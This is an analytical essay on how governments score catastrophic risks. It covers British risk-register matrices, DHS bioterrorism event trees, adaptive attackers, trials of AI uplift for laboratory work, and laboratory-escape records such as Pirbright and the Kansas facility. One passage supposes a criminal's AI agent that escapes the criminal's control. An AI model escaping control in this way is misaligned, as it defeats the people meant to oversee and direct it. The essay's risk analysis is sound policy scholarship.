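| 5 | Over 25% | 13.4% | 5.6% |

Officials lengthened the window for non-malicious risks from two years to five, so some of those risks would have moved to the right on the matrix even if nothing about them had changed. Attacks are scored over two years, so an attack must be about two and a half times as likely as an accident in a given year to get the same score. Each likelihood band is only five times as wide as the one before, so the choice of window moves a large share of risks by a whole column.

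Officials could print a yearly figure beside each score so that readers could compare steady risks directly. For a technology that is improving fast, they would also need to estimate attacks and accidents over the same years. If a case fell between the two, such as a criminal's AI agent that escapes the criminal's control, they would have to decide whether to classify it as an attack or an accident before they knew how many years to consider.

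### Where the impact scale stops

The highest impact level began at just over 1,000 deaths in both the 2023 and 2025 editions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths in the 2026 edition, so the whole scale is probably unchanged. Because the highest level has no upper limit, an accident that killed 2,000 people in Britain would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 2 million.

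Up to that point, the upper limit of each level on the death scale is about five times the one before. If the scale continued this way, level 5 would end at 5,000 deaths. The pandemic scenario, with its 840,000 deaths, and the accident that killed 2 million would both be at level 9, and the death of everyone in Britain would be at level 11. About half of the range that matters for catastrophic risk is therefore above the top of the scale.

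The ceiling does less harm to hospitals and local councils than to ministers comparing risks across the register. Either disaster would overwhelm local services and need a full national response, and local planners can read the estimated death toll in the entry itself. In 2026 officials placed the failure of water infrastructure in the same square as a pandemic. Losing drinking water across a large area could be a catastrophe, but the matrix doesn't show ministers whether officials think the two are even roughly similar in size.

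For the American assessment, Willis and colleagues used a mortality scale that runs from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". It begins to distinguish between death tolls far above the point where the British scale stops doing so. Neither scale would separate a laboratory accident that killed 2,000 people in Britain from one that killed 800,000 there, because both would fall in the top British level and the bottom American one. The American scale also counts deaths worldwide, while the British one counts only deaths in Britain. If a pandemic spread through the whole world at the rates of illness and death in the British scenario, it would kill roughly 100 million people, of whom that scenario counts fewer than 1%.

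Officials could fix much of this by adding two or three levels to the British scale. But the matrix would be larger, most of its new squares would be empty, and there would be more argument over estimates that nobody can check. The extra levels would be of little use to planners who only need to know that a risk belongs in the top group.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Dividing likelihood and impact into bands can also put risks in the wrong order. In the best-known version of this criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks above the larger, measuring each risk by its likelihood multiplied by its consequences.

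Suppose a chemical accident has a 6% chance of happening and would kill 210 people, while a failure of hospital software has a 4% chance and would kill 900. Under the British bands, both have an impact score of 4, but the accident scores 4 for likelihood and the software failure scores 3. The matrix therefore ranks the accident higher, even though its expected death toll (the likelihood multiplied by the number of deaths) is 12.6 and the software failure's is 36.

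Below the top row, such errors are limited. Likelihood and the number of deaths can each vary about fivefold within a middle band, so two risks in the same square can differ in expected deaths by a factor of about 25. The top row has no such limit because the impact scale is open-ended. For example, a 24% chance of 1,100 deaths gets a higher likelihood score than a 4% chance of 800,000 deaths and the same impact score, but the second risk has about 120 times as many expected deaths.

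Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe risks are less likely, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks from technology probably fit this pattern roughly, since small failures are common and enormous ones are rare or have never happened. Cox also argued that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

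British officials have reduced the problem by using bands that grow in proportion, which keeps errors at the low end of the scales smaller than equal-width bands would. But they have also added to it by plotting some attacks as a group, at the average of their scores, to protect secret information. If one attack in a group scored 5 for impact and another scored 1, the group would appear at 3, and a reader could not tell that it included a catastrophic attack. Officials sort chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into smaller, medium and larger ones before grouping them, which avoids the most misleading averages.

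The usual reply to Cox is that nobody should use a matrix to calculate which risk is greatest. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. A council deciding whether it needs a plan for losing its telephones can use the matrix without knowing whether that risk is greater than the risk of drought.

The reply would be stronger if officials used the matrix only in this way. But in the 2026 guide they say that consistent scoring lets practitioners compare threats "accurately" and decide what to do first, and they use likelihood and impact to identify the country's most significant risks. Cox's criticism applies to this use because it is ranking. Ministers who have to divide money between flood defences and laboratory safety, for example, would do better with the underlying estimates and their ranges than with positions on the matrix.

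### What the excluded extremes contain

For new technologies, a harder question is how unlikely a scenario must be before officials exclude it as a "highly unlikely extreme". They exclude the worst versions of each risk, but not every rare catastrophe. Nuclear accidents, for example, have been on the matrix with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood below 1%. In the intelligence vocabulary that the register uses for attacks, "highly unlikely" means 5–25%, the same band in which officials put a pandemic. They evidently mean something much rarer when they exclude extremes, but the phrase alone does not give departments a threshold.

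For many familiar hazards, leaving out the most extreme scenarios does little harm. With river floods, for example, engineers have long records of water levels, and the size of the catchment limits how bad a flood can get. A planner who prepares for a very bad flood has already made most of the preparations needed for an even worse one.

A new technology may have no such limit. Suppose an accident with an engineered organism has a 5% chance of killing 500 people and a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. A department would very likely use the first version as its reasonable worst case and drop the second. The expected death toll is 25 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the dropped version would account for about 98% of the expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far less lopsided. A department that drops the extreme version in effect assumes that they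 are, but nobody can show this for a technology without a record.

The entry test in the older classified edition has a similar weakness, because its threshold for accidents does not depend on their size. An accident with a yearly chance just under 1 in 100,000 would fail the test even if it would kill everyone in Britain, an expected toll of nearly 700 deaths a year. An accident with a 2% yearly chance of killing 200 people would pass, with an expected toll of four deaths a year.

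Governments have sensible reasons to leave out extreme scenarios. No government can stockpile for every imaginable disaster, and a department free to choose any severity could make its own risk look the worst. Officials also say that organisations using the register consider many variations when they write their plans. For some disasters, emergency planning may not help much, and money for prevention would do more good.

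Adding the extreme version to the matrix would not solve the problem either. A pandemic that spreads like the one in the register but kills 30% of those who fall ill, instead of 2.5%, would kill about 10 million people in Britain. The milder pandemic already gets the top impact score, so the deadlier one would get the same score. Because the deadlier one is less likely, it might well get a lower likelihood score, and it would then look like the smaller risk on the matrix.

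A second scenario, for a pandemic that kills almost a third of patients, would still be worth writing down. Nurses, drivers and power station staff might refuse to come to work, and a plan that dealt only with full hospitals would not cover the failure of electricity and food supplies. The register's rule allows a second scenario when it needs significantly different planning. Officials used this rule to give animal diseases four lettered scenarios in 2025, but a pandemic still has only one.

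## Estimating deliberate misuse

Unlike a flood, an attack depends on someone deciding to cause it. To estimate how likely an attack is, assessors have to judge whether someone wants to carry it out (intent), whether they are able to (capability), and whether the target would withstand it (vulnerability). A new technology can change capability within months, while the people who might misuse it and most of their potential targets stay much the same.

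### What intelligence can supply

Intelligence agencies can often learn most about a group's intent. Analysts read what it publishes, intercept its messages and question former members, which may tell them whether it wants mass casualties or would rather attack particular enemies. To judge capability, they look for purchases, recruits with scientific training and failed attempts. A state weapons programme leaves many such traces, but a few people using a commercial AI system and ordinary laboratory suppliers may leave almost none. Agencies therefore probably know least about these small groups, even though new technology helps them more than other actors.

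Governments can gather most of the evidence on vulnerability within their own countries. Engineers can test whether a water company's controls keep an intruder out, and health officials know how much vaccine they have and how quickly hospitals report unusual illnesses.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of intelligence in risk calculations, though they call it "limited, uncertain, and incomplete". They observe that analysts struggle to estimate the absolute probability of an attack but can compare one attack with another. An analyst may have little idea how likely a group is to use nuclear material in the next ten years, yet be confident that spreading radioactive material from a hospital is easier than building a nuclear device. Such comparisons help officials divide a fixed budget among threats but don't show how large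 the budget should be, since the most likely attack could have a 10% chance or a 0.01% chance.

Analysts who avoid numbers can mislead their readers. In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, told the State Department that he meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. Officials there had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his fellow authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

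Estimates also depend on which experts are consulted. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the terrorism experts DHS consulted on threats to infrastructure were largely those who happened to be available. The Council, which advises the American government on science, wanted DHS to record the experts' assumptions and disagreements and to check later how often the experts had been right. The review also described relying less on threat information when it is weak, as FEMA had done in some grant programmes by cutting the weight given to threat from 20% to 10%.

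Officials who ask experts only about known methods of attack will miss new ones, but adding every attack that anyone can imagine makes the list too speculative to plan with. The Council had no solution to this problem.

### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Assessors commonly combine these judgements in one formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attempts the attack, which depends on intent and capability. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Ezell and colleagues write risk as P(A) × P(S | A) × C, where P(A) is threat, P(S | A) is vulnerability and C is consequence. If the yearly chance of an attempt is 2%, the chance of success is 30% and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people, the risk is 0.02 × 0.3 × 1,000, or six expected deaths a year.

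Engineers use the same arithmetic for natural hazards. For a city behind a levee, the threat is a storm surge and the vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans, some levees collapsed at water levels they should have withstood, because the soil under them was weaker than engineers expected. An attacker might have targeted those levees because of their weak soil, whereas the storm hit them regardless of it.

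Multiplying three separately estimated averages is safe only if the quantities are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Suppose a site is badly guarded in half of all weeks, when an attack would succeed 60% of the time, and well guarded in the other half, when it would succeed 20% of the time. Its average vulnerability is 40%. If an attacker can't tell the weeks apart and attacks in 2% of them, the chance of a successful attack in a given week is 0.8%, as the formula gives. An attacker who can tell them apart will strike only in the badly guarded weeks. If he attacks in 4% of those, he still attacks in 2% of all weeks, but his weekly chance of success is 1.2%, which is 50% higher than the formula gives.

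When officials use the formula to choose defences, they also assume that the threat will stay the same, although attackers who notice new guards at one site may go somewhere else. Officials lower only the vulnerability figure for the site they plan to protect. For this reason the National Research Council concluded that the multiplication was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. Assessors could in principle estimate probabilities that reflect how the terms depend on each other, but they could not so easily represent how attackers respond to defences. The Council still advised DHS to keep threat, vulnerability and consequence as headings for its analysis. Two years earlier, Louis Anthony Cox, the critic of risk matrices, had argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that methods based on the formula can fail to direct money to where it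 would reduce risk most.

### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

The main dispute over these methods concerned biological weapons. A presidential directive in 2004 called for regular assessments of the biological threat, and DHS completed the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment on 31 January 2006, according to the National Research Council. It ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths terrorists could be expected to cause with each.

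DHS borrowed its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear engineering. To assess a reactor, engineers break each possible accident into a chain of smaller events, estimate the probability of each event and multiply those probabilities together. An event tree is a branching diagram that shows all the chains.

The DHS tree had 17 stages. It began with how often a group starts an attack, then covered the choice of target and agent, followed by acquisition, production, transport and release. At four stages the authorities had a chance to stop the attempt, and at the last one they might detect the release. Each branch had a probability, which could depend on earlier events.

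In a much smaller tree, a group that starts an attempt might have a 10% chance of choosing a certain agent, a 20% chance of producing it and a 50% chance of avoiding arrest. The probability of that path is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%. If the attack would kill 2,000 people, the path contributes 20 expected deaths. The analyst then adds up the contributions of all the paths.

The full tree allowed about a billion paths, but many ended early because the group failed to make the agent or the authorities caught the group. A reviewing committee reported in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (National Academies Press) that one agent had only 1,184 scenarios, while another had 192,928. Given that a particular agent was used, a typical scenario had a probability of about one in ten billion and could kill tens of thousands of people.

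Because the experts were unsure of the probabilities, DHS gave each one a range and had a computer draw values from the ranges 500 times for each agent. The committee, which the National Research Council had appointed at DHS's request, showed that this work was unnecessary for calculating the average risk. If an expert thinks a branch has a probability between 10% and 30%, with an average of 20%, the expected deaths are the same as if she had said 20%.

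The committee also found a mistake in how DHS estimated the number of repeated attacks. If a group has a probability λ of getting away with each further attack, the expected total, including the first, is 1 / (1 − λ). When λ is 0.9, the expected total is 10. The formula in the 2006 assessment gave 1.25, and the one DHS's contractor offered as a replacement gave 91.

Another criticism matters more for emerging technologies. DHS divided all its results by the total risk, so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. The committee pointed out that if better detectors and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent to a third, none of the reported figures would change. The figures would also stay the same if new laboratory methods made every agent three times as dangerous. The assessment could show which agent posed the greatest risk, but not whether the total risk was growing.

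The assessment also started from a fixed list of agents, which leaves out organisms that have not been designed yet. The committee advised DHS to develop a way to quickly assess newly recognised and poorly understood threats.

### Treating an attacker's choice as chance

The event tree treated an attacker's decisions as random events, like the failure of a valve. Experts had to estimate in advance how likely terrorists were to choose each target and agent. If scientists later discovered that an agent was far deadlier than expected, the estimated deaths would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee argued that these probabilities should instead come from an analysis of what attackers want and know.

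It suggested several alternatives in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, also from the National Academies Press. One was a decision tree, in which arrests and technical failures are still matters of chance but the attacker makes whichever choice would do the most expected damage. Another was a three-move optimisation. The defender invests in defences that the attacker can see, the attacker picks the worst remaining attack, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. If *D*(*d*, *a*) is the expected damage from attack *a* against defences *d*, and *M*(*d*, *a*) is the most damage the defender can then prevent, the defender chooses *d* to solve

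min<sub>*d*</sub> max<sub>*a*</sub> [*D*(*d*, *a*) − *M*(*d*, *a*)]

The committee also proposed game theory and red teams, which are groups of people who play the attackers. Red teams are fairly cheap and can reveal weaknesses officials have overlooked, but they don't show how to divide money among defences.

The committee's final report, in September 2008, recommended that DHS stop basing decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. This was much harsher than the interim report of early 2007, which had called the method "adequate but incomplete".

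DHS (2008) wrote a long rebuttal after seeing a draft. It said that the intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and the likely consequences when they estimated probabilities. It also objected that the committee's model assumed that attackers knew too much. Even the American government could not always predict the effects of a biological attack with its sophisticated models, and terrorists had nothing comparable. A realistic model would need to include the consequences that terrorists *expect*, and intelligence agencies have little information about those.

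DHS had also run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, which it said confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. It defended dividing by the total by saying that White House officials had asked for relative risk and that analysts could undo the division at the "push of a button". It acknowledged one mathematical mistake in the assessment but said it had not affected the results.

In the 2008 version, DHS corrected that mistake and adopted a new way of calculating relative risk, which still did not show how large the risks were in absolute terms. DHS said the new version already included several of the committee's earlier recommendations, and it planned to work on decision models the following year. It later promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in future editions, due every two years. It kept the event tree, and with it the feature the committee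 had objected to most.

People from both sides then continued the argument in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment, co-wrote the 2010 defence of event trees. Brown and Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown had served on the reviewing committee.

### When attackers adapt

Suppose terrorists can attack by two routes. Attacks by route A succeed 40% of the time and attacks by route B 35%. The government can afford only one of two defences. A concentrated defence would cut route A's success rate to 10% and leave route B's at 35%, while a broad defence would cut both to 30%. The table shows how often an attack succeeds, depending on how attackers choose their route.

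| Attackers' behaviour | No new defence | Concentrated defence | Broad defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between the routes | 37.5% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Always pick the best route | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| Keep using route A regardless | 40% | 10% | 30% |

An analyst who assumes attackers split evenly between the routes will estimate that the concentrated defence lowers their success rate by 15 percentage points. If attackers pick the best route, the rate falls by only five points, because they switch to route B. The analyst will also recommend the wrong defence, since the broad one works better against attackers who adapt. The error is largest for an analyst who correctly works out that attackers now prefer route A but assumes they will stay on it. That analyst will expect the success rate to fall to 10%, when the true figure is 35%.

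DHS and its reviewers disagree partly about how many attackers belong in the second row and how many in the third. Suppose all attackers plan to use route A, but a share *q* notice the concentrated defence and switch. Attacks then succeed with probability 0.10 × (1 − *q*) + 0.35 × *q*. With these numbers, the concentrated defence is better than the broad defence, under which 30% of attacks succeed, as long as fewer than 80% of attackers switch.

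DHS was right that terrorists cannot work out which agent would kill the most people, but in this example they can adapt just by noticing a defence and trying something else. That is easy when the defence is visible, such as a row of scanners, and harder when it is a sensor they have never heard of.

Ezell and colleagues accept that analysts should re-estimate the probabilities after each new defence. They suggest showing decision-makers the old and new figures together, since nobody can be sure how much attackers have noticed. In the example, analysts would report both 10% and 35%. This is more honest than reporting either figure alone, but it leaves the minister to guess *q*.

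Brown and Cox argue that even careful re-estimation can fail, because attackers may know things that the defender does not. In their example, plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The government can defend against one plan, cutting the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Since B looks more likely to work to everyone, an ordinary analysis would recommend defending against B alone.

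But the attacker may be able to test plan B first and switch to A if B won't work. In that case, there is a 40% chance that he chooses A. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and splitting the defence saves 576,000. Brown and Cox therefore recommend considering all the probabilities that an informed attacker might act on, and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case.

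They also suggest that well-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, because such attackers will give up when they learn that neither plan would work. But with the numbers they give, an attacker who can test both plans succeeds 72% of the time, while one who can test neither chooses B and succeeds 60% of the time. The first attacker gives up 28% of the time, but every attack he launches succeeds. A technology that let people easily check their plans before acting would therefore raise the risk, even if it reduced the number of attacks.

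### How technology widens the pool

New technology can raise the number of capable attackers without changing anyone's intentions. Suppose 10,000 people in the world would carry out a biological attack if they could, and one in 10,000 of them has the skill to do it. If technology raises the proportion to one in 1,000, the number of capable attackers rises from one to ten.

It would be a mistake to calculate the first figure by multiplying the number of people with intent by the share of the whole population with the right training. Acquiring advanced laboratory skills takes years of supervised work, and people who want to kill strangers may be less likely than others to complete it. If so, fewer people have so far had both intent and capability than chance would predict. A tool that provided the skill without the years of training would weaken this protection, and the risk could grow faster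 than the number of skilled people.

A complicated attack also requires several steps to go right. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attempt has a 3.1% chance of working. If AI raised the chance for one step to 90%, perhaps by giving better advice on planning, the overall chance would rise only to 5.6%. If it raised the chance for every step to 70%, the overall chance would be 16.8%. Assessors therefore need to know whether a technology helps with all the difficult steps or only with those that involve reading and writing.

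### Measuring uplift in the laboratory

Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people do with and without access to an AI system. In an early exercise published in 2024, RAND had teams plan biological attacks on paper, some with the help of AI chatbots. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were between teams that had chatbots and teams that didn't. Those chatbots are long out of date, and a plan on paper doesn't show whether its author could do the laboratory work.

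Hong and colleagues tested the laboratory work itself in a randomized trial reported in February 2026. Some of the 153 novices had access to AI models from mid-2025, and the others had the internet but no AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, four people completed the sequence with AI and five without it.

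With so few successes, a trial of this size would more often than not have missed an effect by the usual statistical test, even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The researchers therefore also pooled the results for individual tasks, since people completed many more of these. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a moderate decrease in success to a large increase. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

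The trial is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It would have detected a large effect, such as half the AI group finishing. But the results do not establish that the uplift was zero, and an assessor would represent them better with a range that includes zero and a modest increase.

The trial is also weak evidence about the models people use now. AI systems have improved a good deal since mid-2025, as the British government's tests of cyber tasks show, and users have had longer to learn how to get useful help from them. Progress on cyber tasks may not carry over to laboratory work, where a person still has to notice that a sample looks wrong and know what to do about it. Only another trial can show whether it does, and nobody appears to have published a comparable one with 2026 models. Laboratory trials take months to run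 and analyse, so their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

Testing novices also leaves out people who may matter more. People with a biology degree and some laboratory experience already have many of the practical skills, so advice on the few difficult steps could help them more than it helps beginners. It could also help them less if they would have solved those problems anyway. An assessor therefore needs separate estimates of uplift for a beginner who starts with a 6% chance of success and a trained person who starts at 40%, along with an estimate of how many people in each group might want to cause harm.

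### What the rarity of past attacks shows

Anyone who forecasts the chance of a biological attack has to decide how far the past record predicts future attacks. Few people have attacked others with biological weapons outside war, and no terrorist has killed thousands with them. Some analysts attribute this to lasting obstacles, because the work has many steps and requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and because most violent groups are satisfied with guns and bombs. Others think the main obstacle is a lack of expertise, which AI and cheaper laboratory tools are reducing, so the past record is becoming a poor guide to the risk.

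The best-known cases support the first view as a description of the past. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money and members with scientific training. It also tried to use biological weapons, but it lacked the right expertise and killed nobody with them. The anthrax letters that reached American offices in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who had spent his career acquiring that expertise.

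The same cases also show why the record may not last. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent but lacked the capability, which is the part technology can change. If most would-be attackers have failed because they lacked knowledge that an AI system can supply, better systems will make a large difference. If they have failed because they lacked practical skill or materials, or if hardly anyone has tried, the difference will be smaller. Two famous cases are not enough to determine which is true.

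The example of the two routes implies a further difficulty, which is that attackers who pick the best available method never reveal how good their second choice was. Suppose a group thinks a bombing has a 35% chance of serving its purpose and a biological attack has a 5% chance. It will choose the bomb. If technology raises the second figure to 30%, the group will still choose the bomb, and an analyst who counts biological attacks will see no change. If the figure then rises to 40%, the group will switch. Analysts therefore can't tell from decades without biological attacks whether the obstacles to them have hardly changed or almost disappeared.

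Real groups are less calculating than this, and habit and a fear of handling pathogens probably keep many of them away from biological weapons even when such weapons would suit their aims. They are therefore unlikely to all switch suddenly. But a catastrophic attack needs only one group to switch, so assessors can't be very reassured by what most groups would do.

The trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence for both views. More than nine in ten novices failed with or without AI, which suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. But about one in fifteen of those without AI completed the core sequence. This suggests that a lack of formal training is a weaker barrier than the historical record alone implies. The chance of carrying out an attack would be far lower than one in fifteen, because these novices worked in a laboratory that someone else had equipped and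 had no reason to hide what they were doing.

On balance, the past record is a reasonable guide to the next year or two for untrained people acting alone. It is a poor guide for people with some training or for a 30-year assessment. Assessors would learn more from attempts and failures than from successful attacks. If intelligence agencies began to find more groups trying biological methods, or the same kinds of group getting further before they failed, that would be evidence that the obstacles were falling, even if no attack had yet succeeded.

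## Estimating laboratory accidents

Accidents ought to be easier to estimate than attacks, because nobody is trying to get round the defences and laboratories have had accidents for as long as they have existed. Analysts usually begin with that record. They count past incidents and divide by the number of laboratory-years in which these happened, one laboratory-year being one laboratory open for one year. They then multiply by the chance that an incident starts an outbreak and by the harm the outbreak would do. For a country with *N* laboratories,

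expected harm per year = *N* × *r* × *q* × *C*

where *r* is the number of incidents per laboratory-year, *q* is the chance that an incident starts an outbreak, and *C* is the average harm from an outbreak.

### Where the numbers come from

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security expert Thomas Inglesby applied this method to experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily. American laboratories working with especially dangerous pathogens had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, so *r* was about 0.2%. In models of how influenza spreads, *q*, the chance that one infected worker sets off a pandemic, ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying *r* by *q* gives each laboratory doing the work a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of setting off a pandemic each year.

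Their other source for *r* gave a much higher figure. Laboratories run by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% a year for each full-time worker. At that rate, a laboratory with ten such workers would have a 10% chance of an infection each year, 50 times the figure from the first source.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose team had done some of these experiments, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory. He multiplied in the protection from each safety measure and concluded that a worker would pass on an infection less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not believe this estimate, and it is hard to believe, because an unforeseen failure that bypassed several safety measures at once would make it wrong by a factor of 33,000 even if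 such a failure happened only once in a million years.

Real incidents give only a rough estimate of *q*. In 2003 and 2004, researchers caught SARS, a coronavirus disease that had just caused an international epidemic, in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The researchers in Singapore and Taipei infected nobody else, while the Beijing infections led to an outbreak of nine cases and one death. One outbreak from three incidents suggests a *q* of a third, but with so few incidents the true value could be anything from about 1% to 90%.

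*C* varies even more. Brucellosis rarely spreads from person to person, yet more than 10,000 people tested positive for it after a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, released the bacteria into the air in 2019. An analyst who counted accidents only in laboratories, and not in factories, would miss this one.

### What under-reporting does to the estimate

Blacksell and colleagues published the broadest recent review of such incidents in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024. They searched journals and news reports for 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people who had caught an infection in a laboratory, eight of whom died. Half of the 309 had caught one type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. The researchers also found 16 escapes of pathogens from laboratories, including three each of anthrax, SARS and polio and two of foot-and-mouth disease.

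These totals average 14 infections and fewer than one escape a year worldwide, both almost certainly too low. Blacksell and colleagues say that relying on public reports biases their results, and they call for a formal global reporting system. A worker with a mild fever may never connect it with her job, and a laboratory that publishes its mistakes risks its funding and reputation. Even complete counts wouldn't be enough to calculate *r*, because nobody knows how many laboratories were open in those years.

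Under-reporting doesn't always make the final estimate too low. If laboratories report only 20 of 100 infections, but those 20 include the only two that started outbreaks, an analyst's figure for the infection rate, *r*, will be five times too low. Her figure for the chance that an infection starts an outbreak, *q*, will be 10% instead of 2%, which is five times too high, so the errors cancel when she multiplies the two figures. This happens only if she takes both figures from the same reports. If she takes *r* from the reports and *q* from a computer model, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did, her estimate will be five times too low.

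Untraced laboratory outbreaks also introduce errors that don't cancel out. Investigators have the best chance of tracing an outbreak to a laboratory when the strain no longer circulates in nature. They have much less evidence when the laboratory was studying a virus recently collected from wild animals, since the same virus could have reached people directly from animals. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent old laboratory strains relative to recently collected viruses.

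### Pirbright, 2007

An outbreak can be easy to trace when the strain is distinctive. In August 2007, for example, cattle on a farm in Surrey, in southern England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease. Scientists identified the strain as one first isolated in 1967, which laboratories still used but which no longer circulated among animals. A government research institute and a commercial vaccine maker were both using it at Pirbright, a few miles away.

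Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried contaminated mud to the farm. The organisations on the site had known that the drains needed work but had argued about who should pay. The disease reached eight farms or other premises before officials eradicated it. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and farmers about £100 million, compared with more than £8 billion for the natural outbreak of 2001.

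The Pirbright escape started with neglected maintenance, for which several organisations shared responsibility. An analyst who had looked only at spills and needle injuries inside the laboratories would have missed it. The site had expert staff and a government licence, so neither proves that a laboratory's accident rate is very low.

### The British register's entry

In the laboratory accident scenario in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*, an infectious influenza-type pathogen escapes and spreads through close contact. Some people die, others need hospital treatment, and the incident lasts several weeks, until health workers have traced and treated everyone affected. Officials gave this scenario an impact score of 2 out of 5 ("limited") and put its likelihood in the lowest band, under 0.2% over five years.

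The estimated impact is low because officials assume that almost everything after the escape goes well. The Cabinet Office's *Accidental work-related (laboratory) release of a hazardous pathogen*, the online version of the entry, describes a scenario in which doctors identify the pathogen quickly, the outbreak stays local, and antiviral drugs work and are available at once. Officials say the effects on human welfare are hard to estimate with confidence. They also describe a more likely version, in which the worker reports the exposure, gets treatment and infects nobody, but none in which the drugs fail or the outbreak spreads across the country. They do acknowledge that the speed of the outbreak would depend on how well drugs worked and how soon somebody noticed it.

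A 0.2% chance over five years is about 0.04% a year, or once in 2,500 years. British laboratories have started small outbreaks more often than that. In 1973 a technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory, and two people who caught it from her died. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Both outbreaks were probably smaller than the one in the official scenario, and Britain has since given up its smallpox stocks and tightened its rules.

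But the record since 1978 cannot confirm the official figure either. If British laboratories have started no outbreak among the public in those 48 years, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance of one is below about 6%. To be as confident that it is below 0.04%, the analyst would need about 7,500 years without an outbreak. The official score must therefore rest on a judgement about how well the safety rules work, and officials have not published the reasoning behind it.

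The UK government kept the laboratory accident entry in the 2025 edition and again rated its impact as limited. It did not announce the entry's removal in 2026, so the entry is presumably still included. A repeat of the Pirbright leak would probably come under a different entry, for a major outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. In 2023 officials rated the impact of such an outbreak as "significant", two levels above the laboratory accident, and put its likelihood at 0.2–1%.

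### The Kansas laboratory

The most detailed public argument about the chance of a laboratory escape arose from planning for the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility, an animal disease laboratory. In January 2009, DHS chose Manhattan, Kansas, as the site. The facility would replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. Scientists at the new facility would study foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people but spreads very fast among cattle and pigs, and viruses such as Nipah that can kill humans.

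The laboratory's location in Manhattan, Kansas, worried many people. The United States had been free of foot-and-mouth disease since 1929 and had kept research on the live virus off the mainland since 1937. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site. After the Government Accountability Office criticised DHS's analysis, Congress withheld construction money until DHS had assessed the site's risks and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment. DHS's first assessment and its later update covered accidents but not deliberate release.

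Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported that the first assessment put the chance of an escape causing an outbreak at nearly 70% over 50 years, with a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The Lawrence Journal-World (2010) explained that the Council had calculated the 70% itself from numbers in DHS's report. DHS had described the risk as very low compared with the risk of the disease arriving from abroad, but the Council found no evidence for that conclusion.

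The National Research Council thought that even 70% might be too low. In its *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010), it objected that DHS had left out routine work such as the daily cleaning of rooms that hold large animals. *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors*, a chapter of the same review, lists features of the site that DHS had also overlooked. The laboratory would be next to a veterinary college, whose animal patients could catch the virus and carry it home, and close to a football stadium with 52,200 seats. DHS had looked at the nearest hospital, which had one infectious disease doctor, but not at others in the area.

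Congress then told DHS to redo its risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) gives the results.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 update |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | An outbreak, by the two likeliest routes of escape | An escape, through any of 142 events |
| Chance over 50 years | 70% | 0.11% |
| Yearly chance | 2.4% | 0.0022% (1 in 46,000) |
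| Likeliest cause | Human error | Earthquakes and tornadoes |
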